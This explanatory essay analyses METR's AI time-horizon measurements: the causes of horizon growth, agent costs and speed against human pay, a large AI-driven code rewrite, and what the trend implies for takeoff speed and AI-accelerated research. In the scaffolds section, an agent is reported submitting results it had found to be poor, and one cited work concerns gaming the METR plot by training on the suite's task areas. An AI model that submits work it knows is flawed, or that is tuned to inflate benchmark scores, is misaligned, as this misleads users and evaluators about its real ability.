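Horizons have grown while companies rapidly increased their spending on compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that spending can't keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030, when it would reach trillions of dollars. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute would grow at half its previous rate from 2029. If horizons depend only on effective compute, halving its growth rate would double the horizon doubling time from three and a half months to seven, but horizons would still grow without limit.

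Long tasks may be harder to train on, because a single grade for a month of work gives little information about which decisions were good. Longer projects also tend to include more open-ended choices, which models already handle worse than checkable work. METR could therefore keep measuring rapid growth on its task suite for some time after progress on most long projects had slowed.

Research may yield less as the easier ideas run out. This accounted for the largest delay in Lifland's May 2025 revision. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns in research at Anthropic, where AI is already speeding up the work. The public can't fully check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D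 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. None had appeared by November 2026, which weakens the case for an early slowdown but is little evidence against a later one, because a curve approaching a ceiling looks exponential until it gets close. In logistic growth, the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If horizons had a ceiling of 400 hours, the growth rate at 40 hours would be only 10% below its starting value. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4 months, and METR's data are too imprecise to reveal that change.

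Kokotajlo also worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, because building and timing ever-longer tasks costs too much, and that nobody could then tell steady exponential growth from growth heading toward infinity. TH2 has postponed that problem, but most of its human completion times are estimates. If estimators overstate task lengths by more as tasks get longer, steady exponential growth will look like the start of faster-than-exponential growth.

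## What has driven the growth

How long the doubling of time horizons can continue depends on what has caused it. AI companies have trained models with far more computation, added large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), and given agents better scaffolds and more tokens. These changes overlapped, so the record alone can't show how much each contributed. They could all have worked through the same mechanism, in which a small gain in reliability produces a large gain in horizon.

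### Why small gains in reliability lengthen horizons

Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Its success rate falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has even odds over 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has even odds over 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. (This is the constant-hazard model with steps in place of minutes.)

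If each step takes a human one minute, GPT-4's five-minute horizon corresponds to an accuracy of 87% per step, a one-hour horizon to 98.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon to 99.97%. Going from one hour to 40 therefore requires only about one more percentage point of accuracy per step. Scores on a benchmark of one-minute questions would barely rise while the horizon grew fortyfold.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes this argument and tests how models handle long chains of steps. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words paired with numbers. In each turn, the experimenters named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

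Researchers tested seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though extra knowledge was no help in the task.

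The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because their input included their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the record of earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse as the experimenters inserted more wrong answers. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason in writing before they answer did equally well even when every earlier answer was wrong.

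Written reasoning also let models add up many more numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few steps without it, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 made one in about 1,900.

The formula stops working when an agent can repair its mistakes. On METR's tasks, an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, 99% accuracy per step gives the same 693-step horizon as 99.9% accuracy with no repairs. A longer horizon therefore doesn't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

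Some direct evidence suggests that newer models recover better from mistakes. METR's original study sorted failed runs by cause. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, an early reasoning model. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the finding that reasoning models are less affected by their earlier errors. But o1's failures were probably on harder tasks, and a breakdown of failures doesn't show how often either model recovered in the runs it passed.

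### Training compute

To estimate what compute contributes, researchers need models that differ in compute and little else. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers trained several sizes of model with nearly the same methods. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, which gives

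growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the rate of change of a quantity's logarithm. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, γ was estimated at about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. Most of the horizons used in this estimate were inferred from other benchmarks, and the Llama models were tested on METR's tasks less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations.

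Whitfill and colleagues calculated from γ and METR's results that algorithmic efficiency had improved about 3.5-fold a year. Horizons grew 3.4-fold a year until early 2025, so training compute must have grown about fourfold a year. Compute growth alone would have multiplied horizons by 1.9 a year, and better algorithms alone by 1.8. This nearly even split is very uncertain. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so algorithms could account for anywhere from about a third to 70% of the growth in horizons.

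Better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. If compute is the only limit on their research, halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and colleagues included researchers' labour in the model as well, horizon growth fell by about 45%. They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than it would on trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after compute growth slows.

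The forecast assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. It also starts from the old seven-month doubling time. At the current pace, horizons would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. One version of the model, with diminishing returns to compute, delayed a one-week horizon by seven years, but METR has already measured a horizon of about a week.

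Compute also can't easily explain why growth sped up. With γ at 0.45, a tenfold rise in the horizon in a year requires about 160 times as much effective compute. If training compute was still growing fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have had to improve nearly 40-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Either algorithms improved much faster, or companies found a way of training that lengthens horizons more for the same compute.

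### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the leading candidate explanation for the growth in time horizons. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use RL to reward it for completing tasks. Until 2024 the second stage used a small share of the compute, so companies could scale it up many times over without spending much more in total.

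RL compute can't grow faster than total training compute for long. Suppose RL starts at 1% of training compute and the total grows fourfold a year. If RL's share rises to 10% after one year and 50% after two, RL compute grows 40-fold and then 20-fold. After that, the share can at most double, so RL compute soon has to grow at the same rate as the total. If the rapid growth in RL compute caused time horizons to grow faster, the speed-up should be temporary. The forecast that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 relied on this argument.

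The evidence is consistent with RL having sped up progress. Horizons began growing faster in 2024, when companies scaled up RL, and the speed-up that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools and resembles little of the recent RL training. However, the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up.

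Companies' models also began improving faster at different times. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) examined scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and whichever company was ahead set the frontier. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was just the same gain from RL that OpenAI had seen a year earlier.

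If so, what looks like one lasting speed-up could be two temporary ones. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's continued fast pace to AI's own help with research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's suggestion.

As of August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen no sudden jumps, although companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. If RL caused the faster pace, it did so through many moderate gains.

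Some of those gains may also be specific to the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that OpenAI has openly trained its Codex models for cybersecurity and machine learning engineering, the subjects of most of the suite's tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long.

The predicted slowdown has not clearly appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 3.5 months from there gives about 52 hours a year later. If growth had slowed evenly during 2026, returning to the old seven-month doubling time by December, the horizon would have been about 30 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is between the two, and the error in either model's estimate is larger than the difference. METR's fitted doubling time of 3.6 months is based on more models and favours steady growth. The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 looks wrong, but the data can't rule out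 that one has begun, and one could still come in 2027.

Faster progress in pretraining could also hide a slowdown in gains from RL. Researchers can track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

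LessWrong commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. If so, RL may have driven OpenAI's progress during those two years, and pretraining may have become the main driver in 2026. Like the growth in RL's share, this catch-up would be temporary.

Pretraining progress sped up in 2026, but growth in time horizons did not, so a lower loss may not translate directly into longer tasks. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That could explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two broad indices of AI ability did not. METR's note had less review than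 its usual reports.

### Scaffolds and inference budgets

Some critics credit much of the practical progress of 2025 to commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether these would lengthen the horizons it measures. It normally uses ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, or Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor, while Claude Code can start more agents to search code or plan. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do.

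Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the one it was compared with. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of redrawn samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer one than Triframe did in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in its earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex with other models.

The failed runs suggest why. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished every step of a plan, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. Companies build these products for people who check the agent's work as it goes, but nobody does this during METR's tasks. METR thinks better instructions might help moderately. It did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex, but doubts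 that using this version would more than double the horizon.

Commercial scaffolds may be very useful to programmers, but they explain little of the trend in METR's data. The trend largely excludes them, so it won't end just because their makers run out of improvements.

The effect of the inference budget, the number of tokens an agent may use in a run, is harder to assess. Toby Ord has argued that spending more on inference was the main driver of recent progress. If so, growth should slow when further increases become too expensive. METR's test of Opus 4.5 gives some evidence. The model's results in Claude Code were still improving near its budget of 8 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed when METR raised the budget to 32 million.

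This shows that one model had enough tokens, which METR also checks in its other evaluations. Larger budgets may still have mattered over the years, because a newer model may benefit from extra tokens that wouldn't help an older one. To test this, researchers would have to run old and new models at the same range of budgets and compare where each stops improving.

Running several copies of a model seems to help less than letting one copy reason for longer. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority answer of several attempts only slightly lengthened the chains a model could complete. Multiple attempts help more if a program or a person can pick out the correct one, but even then GPT-5 could solve at most about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. On a success curve with a slope of 0.86, raising the success rate from 50% to 67% would make the horizon about 2.2 times as long.

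Agents working as a team can divide the work and correct one another, rather than only repeat the same attempt. Triframe uses a few copies of a model in roughly this way, and in preliminary tests it did better than ReAct with GPT-5 but worse with Opus 4.5. METR measures horizons with small set-ups like these, so its trend would not include any gains from large teams of agents.

### How far the contributions can be separated

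The effects of RL and inference budgets are particularly hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. R1 could complete far longer chains than DeepSeek-V3 because RL had taught it to reason in writing and it had the tokens to do so. Many of the extra tokens would have been wasted without the training, and the model needed them to use what it had learned, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

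The same problem affects the estimate for compute. Whitfill and colleagues could isolate the effect of a training run's size because Llama and Qwen developers kept their methods nearly constant. No comparable public experiment on frontier models varies RL while holding everything else fixed. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated γ from models trained with little of the RL used today, so their estimate may not apply to a company that spends half of its compute on RL.

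Horizons grew about 3.4-fold a year on the long-run trend but have recently grown about tenfold a year, so the yearly growth factor has roughly tripled. Better scaffolds explain little of this increase. Reinforcement learning (RL) best fits its timing and the kinds of task involved, while the pretraining catch-up and AI's own help with research are plausible explanations for 2026.

These causes would last for different lengths of time. Gains from RL's rising share of compute and from catching up on pretraining have to end, possibly within a year or two, and larger inference budgets eventually become too expensive. Growth in total compute could continue until about 2028 on OpenAI's projections. Help from AI may increase as the models improve. If the temporary causes account for the whole speed-up and end now, horizons would go back to doubling every seven months and grow from 40 hours to about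 430 by November 2028. If they kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 4,000 hours, or two working years, by then.

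## What agents cost and how fast they work compared with people

A time horizon doesn't measure how much an agent's runs cost or how long they take. If two agents both have eight-hour horizons, one might finish an eight-hour task in an hour for $20, while the other takes two days and costs $1,000. METR's chart would show the same horizon for both. An engineer paid $100 an hour would do the task for $800, so only the first agent is cheaper than a person.

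### The cost of one success

The price of a run understates what an agent costs, because the user also pays for failed runs and for finding out which ones failed. If checking catches every failure, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate

METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability describes a version without the checking term, which Erol and colleagues call the "cost-of-pass". Leaving out checking can greatly understate the cost. For example, an agent might succeed half the time at a four-hour task worth $400, with each run costing $20. If a person at $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each result, each success costs (20 + 50)/0.5 = $140. If checking takes two hours, each success costs (20 + 200)/0.5 = $440, more than the task is worth. Cheaper AI would barely help in the second case, because checking alone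 costs $400 per success.

An agent's attempt at a task pays for itself on average when the run and the check together cost less than the task's value multiplied by the success rate. Suppose a task is worth $400, a run costs $20, and the person checking the result is paid $100 an hour. At a 50% success rate, the run and the check can cost up to $200 together, which leaves up to 1 hour 48 minutes for checking. At a 10% success rate, the limit falls to $40 and the checking time to 12 minutes.

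The formula seems to apply only if a user can keep retrying until the agent succeeds, which won't work on tasks the agent fails every time. But the break-even point is the same if the agent gets one attempt at each task and a person does whatever it fails. For 100 of these tasks with half-hour checks, the attempts cost $7,000 and a person does the remaining 50 tasks for $20,000. The total is $27,000, compared with $40,000 if people did every task. With two-hour checks, the total is $42,000.

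Undetected failures can cancel such a saving. If the half-hour check misses five of the 50 failures and each missed failure does $3,000 of damage, the total cost is back to $40,000.

### Whether costs rise as fast as horizons

If horizons triple in a year and the cost of a run at the horizon also triples, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's chart will increasingly show what agents can do regardless of cost, and agents will be able to do long tasks some time before they are affordable.

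Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay from December 2025, tried to find out which is happening. Ord defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon, so the hours are hours of human work. METR told Ord that its total spending on each model couldn't answer the question. It runs agents until their results stop improving, and sometimes goes far past that point. Ord therefore used a METR chart of how the horizon of each model grew with the budget per task:

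| | Cost per human-hour at a smaller budget | Cost per human-hour near the full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Ord was puzzled, though, by how expensive the OpenAI models looked. METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the true costs might be several times lower.

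METR's public records allow a more direct calculation because they include token counts for most runs. Multiplying these counts by market prices gives the approximate cost of each run, which can be compared with what a person would have been paid for the same task. Successful runs near each model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% as much as paying a person. This share did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

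The two methods disagree because Ord's figures are budgets, and most tasks cost much less than the budget. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks too. GPT-5 typically cost $1.29 per task on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed, but reaching a horizon in that range required a budget of more than $10 per task. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore overstates the hourly cost, because it amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by an hour and a half.

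The 3% figure is itself biased low, since agents probably succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs raises the cost noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but makes little difference for most other models. If failures cost as much as successes, an agent at its 50% horizon would cost about 6% of human pay per success, or $24 for the four-hour task above, not counting the cost of checking its work.

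On this evidence, the cost per human-hour replaced has been roughly flat for successive frontier models, and the rise that Ord found depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5. Even at a flat hourly cost, runs at the horizon get more expensive as the horizon gets longer. At 3% of a $100 hourly wage, a successful run on a four-hour task costs $12 and one on a 40-hour task would cost $120. For a task of fixed difficulty, costs are falling. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a given level of ability gets dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

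### When people become the cheaper choice

Agents can be cheap on tasks with a pass mark but poor value on open-ended work, where more effort brings a better result. METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

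METR compared the cost of human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two of them suggested that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026.

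The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the timings. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate, a person would have achieved the larger improvement for $3,750. The contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the agents' changes as too brittle, which would have left about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

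METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They quickly make the easy ones, mostly by adjusting settings, and doubling the budget doesn't double the gain. People start more slowly but keep finding new ideas.

The dollar figures are rough. If 1% of improvement costs only $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Stronger models have come out since, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

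### How spending limits change a measured horizon

A run that reaches its token or time limit without an answer counts as a failure. Long tasks usually need more tokens, so a tight limit makes agents fail long tasks they could otherwise complete, which shortens the horizon. With a budget of a few cents per task, GPT-5 would have a horizon of well under an hour. On METR's newer data, its horizon levels off at about three and a half hours once the budget is large enough.

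METR tries to set its limits high enough that a larger budget would make little difference, as it did for Opus 4.5. Other testers deliberately choose a low limit. According to METR, the UK AI Security Institute capped runs at 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Horizons from these two approaches aren't comparable, even on the same tasks.

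The token limit can also change which model looks better. In another METR chart that Ord examined, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens, but the newer models had much longer horizons when given more tokens.

One way to test whether extravagant spending explains the growth in horizons is to limit an agent's cost to a fraction of human pay. Under one such limit, a run counts as a success only if it also costs less than 1/32 of what a person would be paid. Although this rule excludes some models, horizons in METR's public data since 2024 still double about every three months, almost exactly as fast as they do without it.

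Results may not always level off at an affordable budget. On the NanoGPT problem, the newer models kept improving as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling added a roughly similar amount. A horizon on work like that has little meaning without a stated budget. METR suggests giving the agent as much money as the person would cost, which makes the comparison easy to interpret. For a 40-hour task at $100 an hour, that would be $4,000, over 30 times what a run would cost at the 3% rate. The review adds that people and agents should ideally be told their budget in advance, because anyone would approach a problem differently with a week than with a day.

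### Speed, and waiting for experiments

According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer steps and many of them write code faster than a programmer can. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the set-up, so there is no speed trend to compare with the horizon trend.

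Failures and checking reduce the agent's speed advantage as well as raising the cost. An agent six times as fast as a person would finish an attempt at the four-hour task in 40 minutes. If each attempt takes half an hour to check and half of them succeed, each success takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 5 hours 20 minutes, longer than a person would need to do the task. The user can do other things while the agent runs, but not while checking its work.

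Agents can't think their way through a wait any faster than people can. If a person spends W hours on a task working and E hours waiting for experiments or computation, an agent that works s times as fast needs

W/s + E

hours. Suppose an eight-hour task includes two hours of waiting. An agent that works five times as fast finishes in 3.2 hours, so it is 2.5 times as fast overall. With six hours of waiting it needs 6.4 hours and is only 1.25 times as fast. Even an agent that worked instantly would take six.

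Agents can spend less time waiting if they run experiments in parallel. In METR's NanoGPT test, each agent could use 32 graphics processors at once and keep working while its experiments ran. This reduced waiting compared with an earlier one-machine set-up, and roughly doubled the rate at which agents could spend money on their own thinking. It also helped make experiments the largest expense. The human contributors mostly tried ideas on a single processor, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

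The agents' speed advantage on this problem was small. If Opus 4.8 spent its $10,000 evenly over five days, the maximum length of a run, it needed about 40 hours to reach the 1.3% improvement that corresponds to its $3,300 expenditure horizon. METR estimates that a person would need about 21 hours of work. The agent would still finish before a person working normal hours, but only because it runs day and night.

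Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the result of the last, or when a single experiment is very expensive. A NanoGPT training run takes under two minutes, but METR points out that with the largest models, researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on computation before they learn whether a change to the training method worked.

### A software rewrite with a published bill

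In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) explains that Bun kept having memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler catches automatically. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite the program's 535,496 lines of Zig, with no time for other improvements, but Claude took 11 days.

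Willison (2026) reports a bill of about $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. If the small team had been three engineers at $100 an hour, their year would have cost about $600,000, so the AI cost roughly 28% as much, or $27.50 per human-hour replaced.

That is about nine times the 3% found on METR's tasks, partly because the bill includes a lot of checking. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and other agents then fixed what they found. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. About 92% of the tokens were cached reads, which are text the model had already processed and that providers charge less to process again.

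The speed came largely from working in parallel. At one stage 64 copies of Claude were translating files at the same time, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Waiting was a problem here too, so Sumner banned the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, while they wrote. He left compiling and testing for later.

Checking the new version of Bun also cost unusually little because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. A company without such tests would have had to write them or pay people to review more than a million lines of new code.

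These results don't show that Claude has a one-year time horizon. The year is Sumner's estimate for a team, and nobody timed people doing the same work. The project also split into 1,448 files that agents could translate separately, so it wasn't one coherent task. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, then watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, such as when they began undoing one another's work early on. The project gives no success rate, because it is a single case that Sumner began as a week's trial and decided to keep after most of the tests had passed.

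## What horizon growth says about the speed of takeoff

Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days, a job that would have taken a team a year, but one fast project is weak evidence about the pace of AI research as a whole. Time horizons could measure the speed of takeoff by the calendar time between two chosen horizons, or by whether the horizon's doubling time keeps falling.

### Two measures of takeoff speed

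For the first measure, we choose a horizon H₁ at which takeoff begins and a horizon H₂ at which it ends. If the doubling time T stays constant, takeoff lasts

T × log₂(H₂/H₁)

At 3.6 months per doubling, the answer depends heavily on the endpoints:

| Takeoff begins at | Takeoff ends at | Doublings | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | 3.6 | 13 months |
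| One working week (40 hours) | One working year | 5.6 | 20 months |
| One working month | A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 8.9 | 32 months |
| One working week | A 40-year career | 11 | 39 months |

The same trend therefore gives a takeoff of either about one year or more than three years. Takeoff is supposed to begin at roughly human level, but METR's contractors had a horizon of only 98 minutes, which AI passed in 2025. It is supposed to end far beyond human level, where no human completion times exist to measure against.

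The choice of success rate matters less. If the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind the 50% horizon and the doubling time is constant, measuring takeoff by the 80% horizon puts its start and end later by the same amount, so its duration stays the same. If doublings are getting shorter, takeoff measured this way still comes later but takes less time.

The formula can't give a usable estimate of how long takeoff lasts if the endpoint is an infinite horizon. With a constant doubling time, takeoff would never end. If doubling times kept getting shorter, the estimate would depend almost entirely on how fast we assume they shrink.

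The second measure, the change in doubling time, needs no endpoints. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so horizons now grow almost twice as fast as before. Using this measure still requires choosing a baseline period, a task suite and how long a fall must last to count. Switching from TH1.0 to TH1.1 alone cut the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

A real fall in the doubling time also takes a long time to confirm. Suppose it dropped from 3.6 months to three. After a year, the horizon would be 1.6 times as long as it would have been without the drop, a difference within the usual error of a single estimate. After two years it would be 2.5 times as long, but by then horizons would have grown more than a hundredfold.

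### From longer horizons to faster research

Both measures describe the tasks that agents can do, whereas arguments for a fast takeoff are about how quickly research advances. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, explained that to estimate the second from the first, researchers would need to observe people doing tasks of a known length with help from an AI with a known horizon. They would record the time spent writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and writing code by hand. The speed-up on a task is its normal length divided by the total time recorded.

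Kwa notes that this requires detailed data, such as screen recordings or code editor logs. Amy Deng of METR used one possible source, 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff, to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gains.

The speed-up on coding tasks then has to be converted into a speed-up of research. Kwa (2026) did this in a July note with a standard economic model. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises with the square root of the coding speed-up. Research also needs compute for experiments. In a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research is proportional to

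(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The table follows an eight-hour coding task through these steps. The times are invented, and doubling the horizon is assumed to halve the work left to do by hand:

| | Before | After the horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Waiting | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checking | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Work by hand | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 4 hours | 3 hours |
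| Speed-up on coding | 2× | 2.7× |
| Speed-up of the researcher | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Speed-up of research, with compute unchanged | 1.2× | 1.3× |

In this example, doubling the horizon makes research about 8% faster. The gain would be smaller if the remaining failures were harder to fix, as Kwa expects. But later doublings could matter much more. If agents also learned to check their own work and do the rest of a researcher's job, the human time in the table would shrink towards zero, and experiments would become the main limit on speed.

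### Trials with developers and researchers

METR's first direct test of whether AI speeds up software developers found that it slowed them down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

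The best agents of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour, so a horizon of that length didn't guarantee any speed-up. These developers also knew their code well and, like METR's own maintainers, probably worked much faster than a newcomer, which left less time for an agent to save.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

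METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

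Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked about the value of their work in three different ways, and the median increases were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

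In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), METR gave every participant the same task so that nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

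That speed-up comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave, since nobody worked without AI. It was also measured on a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work agents do best. Because the experiment counted only active human time, it doesn't show how many days the better model would save on a project with a lot of waiting.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

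By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If they had previously spent half their time coding, Kwa's model implies that researchers became √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. The result hardly changes if code can replace other research work either more easily or less easily than the basic model assumes.

The estimated speed-up changes more if the new code is less valuable. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrected for a factor of 1.8, assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code, and got a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times, compared with an overall estimate of about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, even a speed-up of 2.8 times would make research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would take a speed-up of 3.5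 times.

METR then had inside access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

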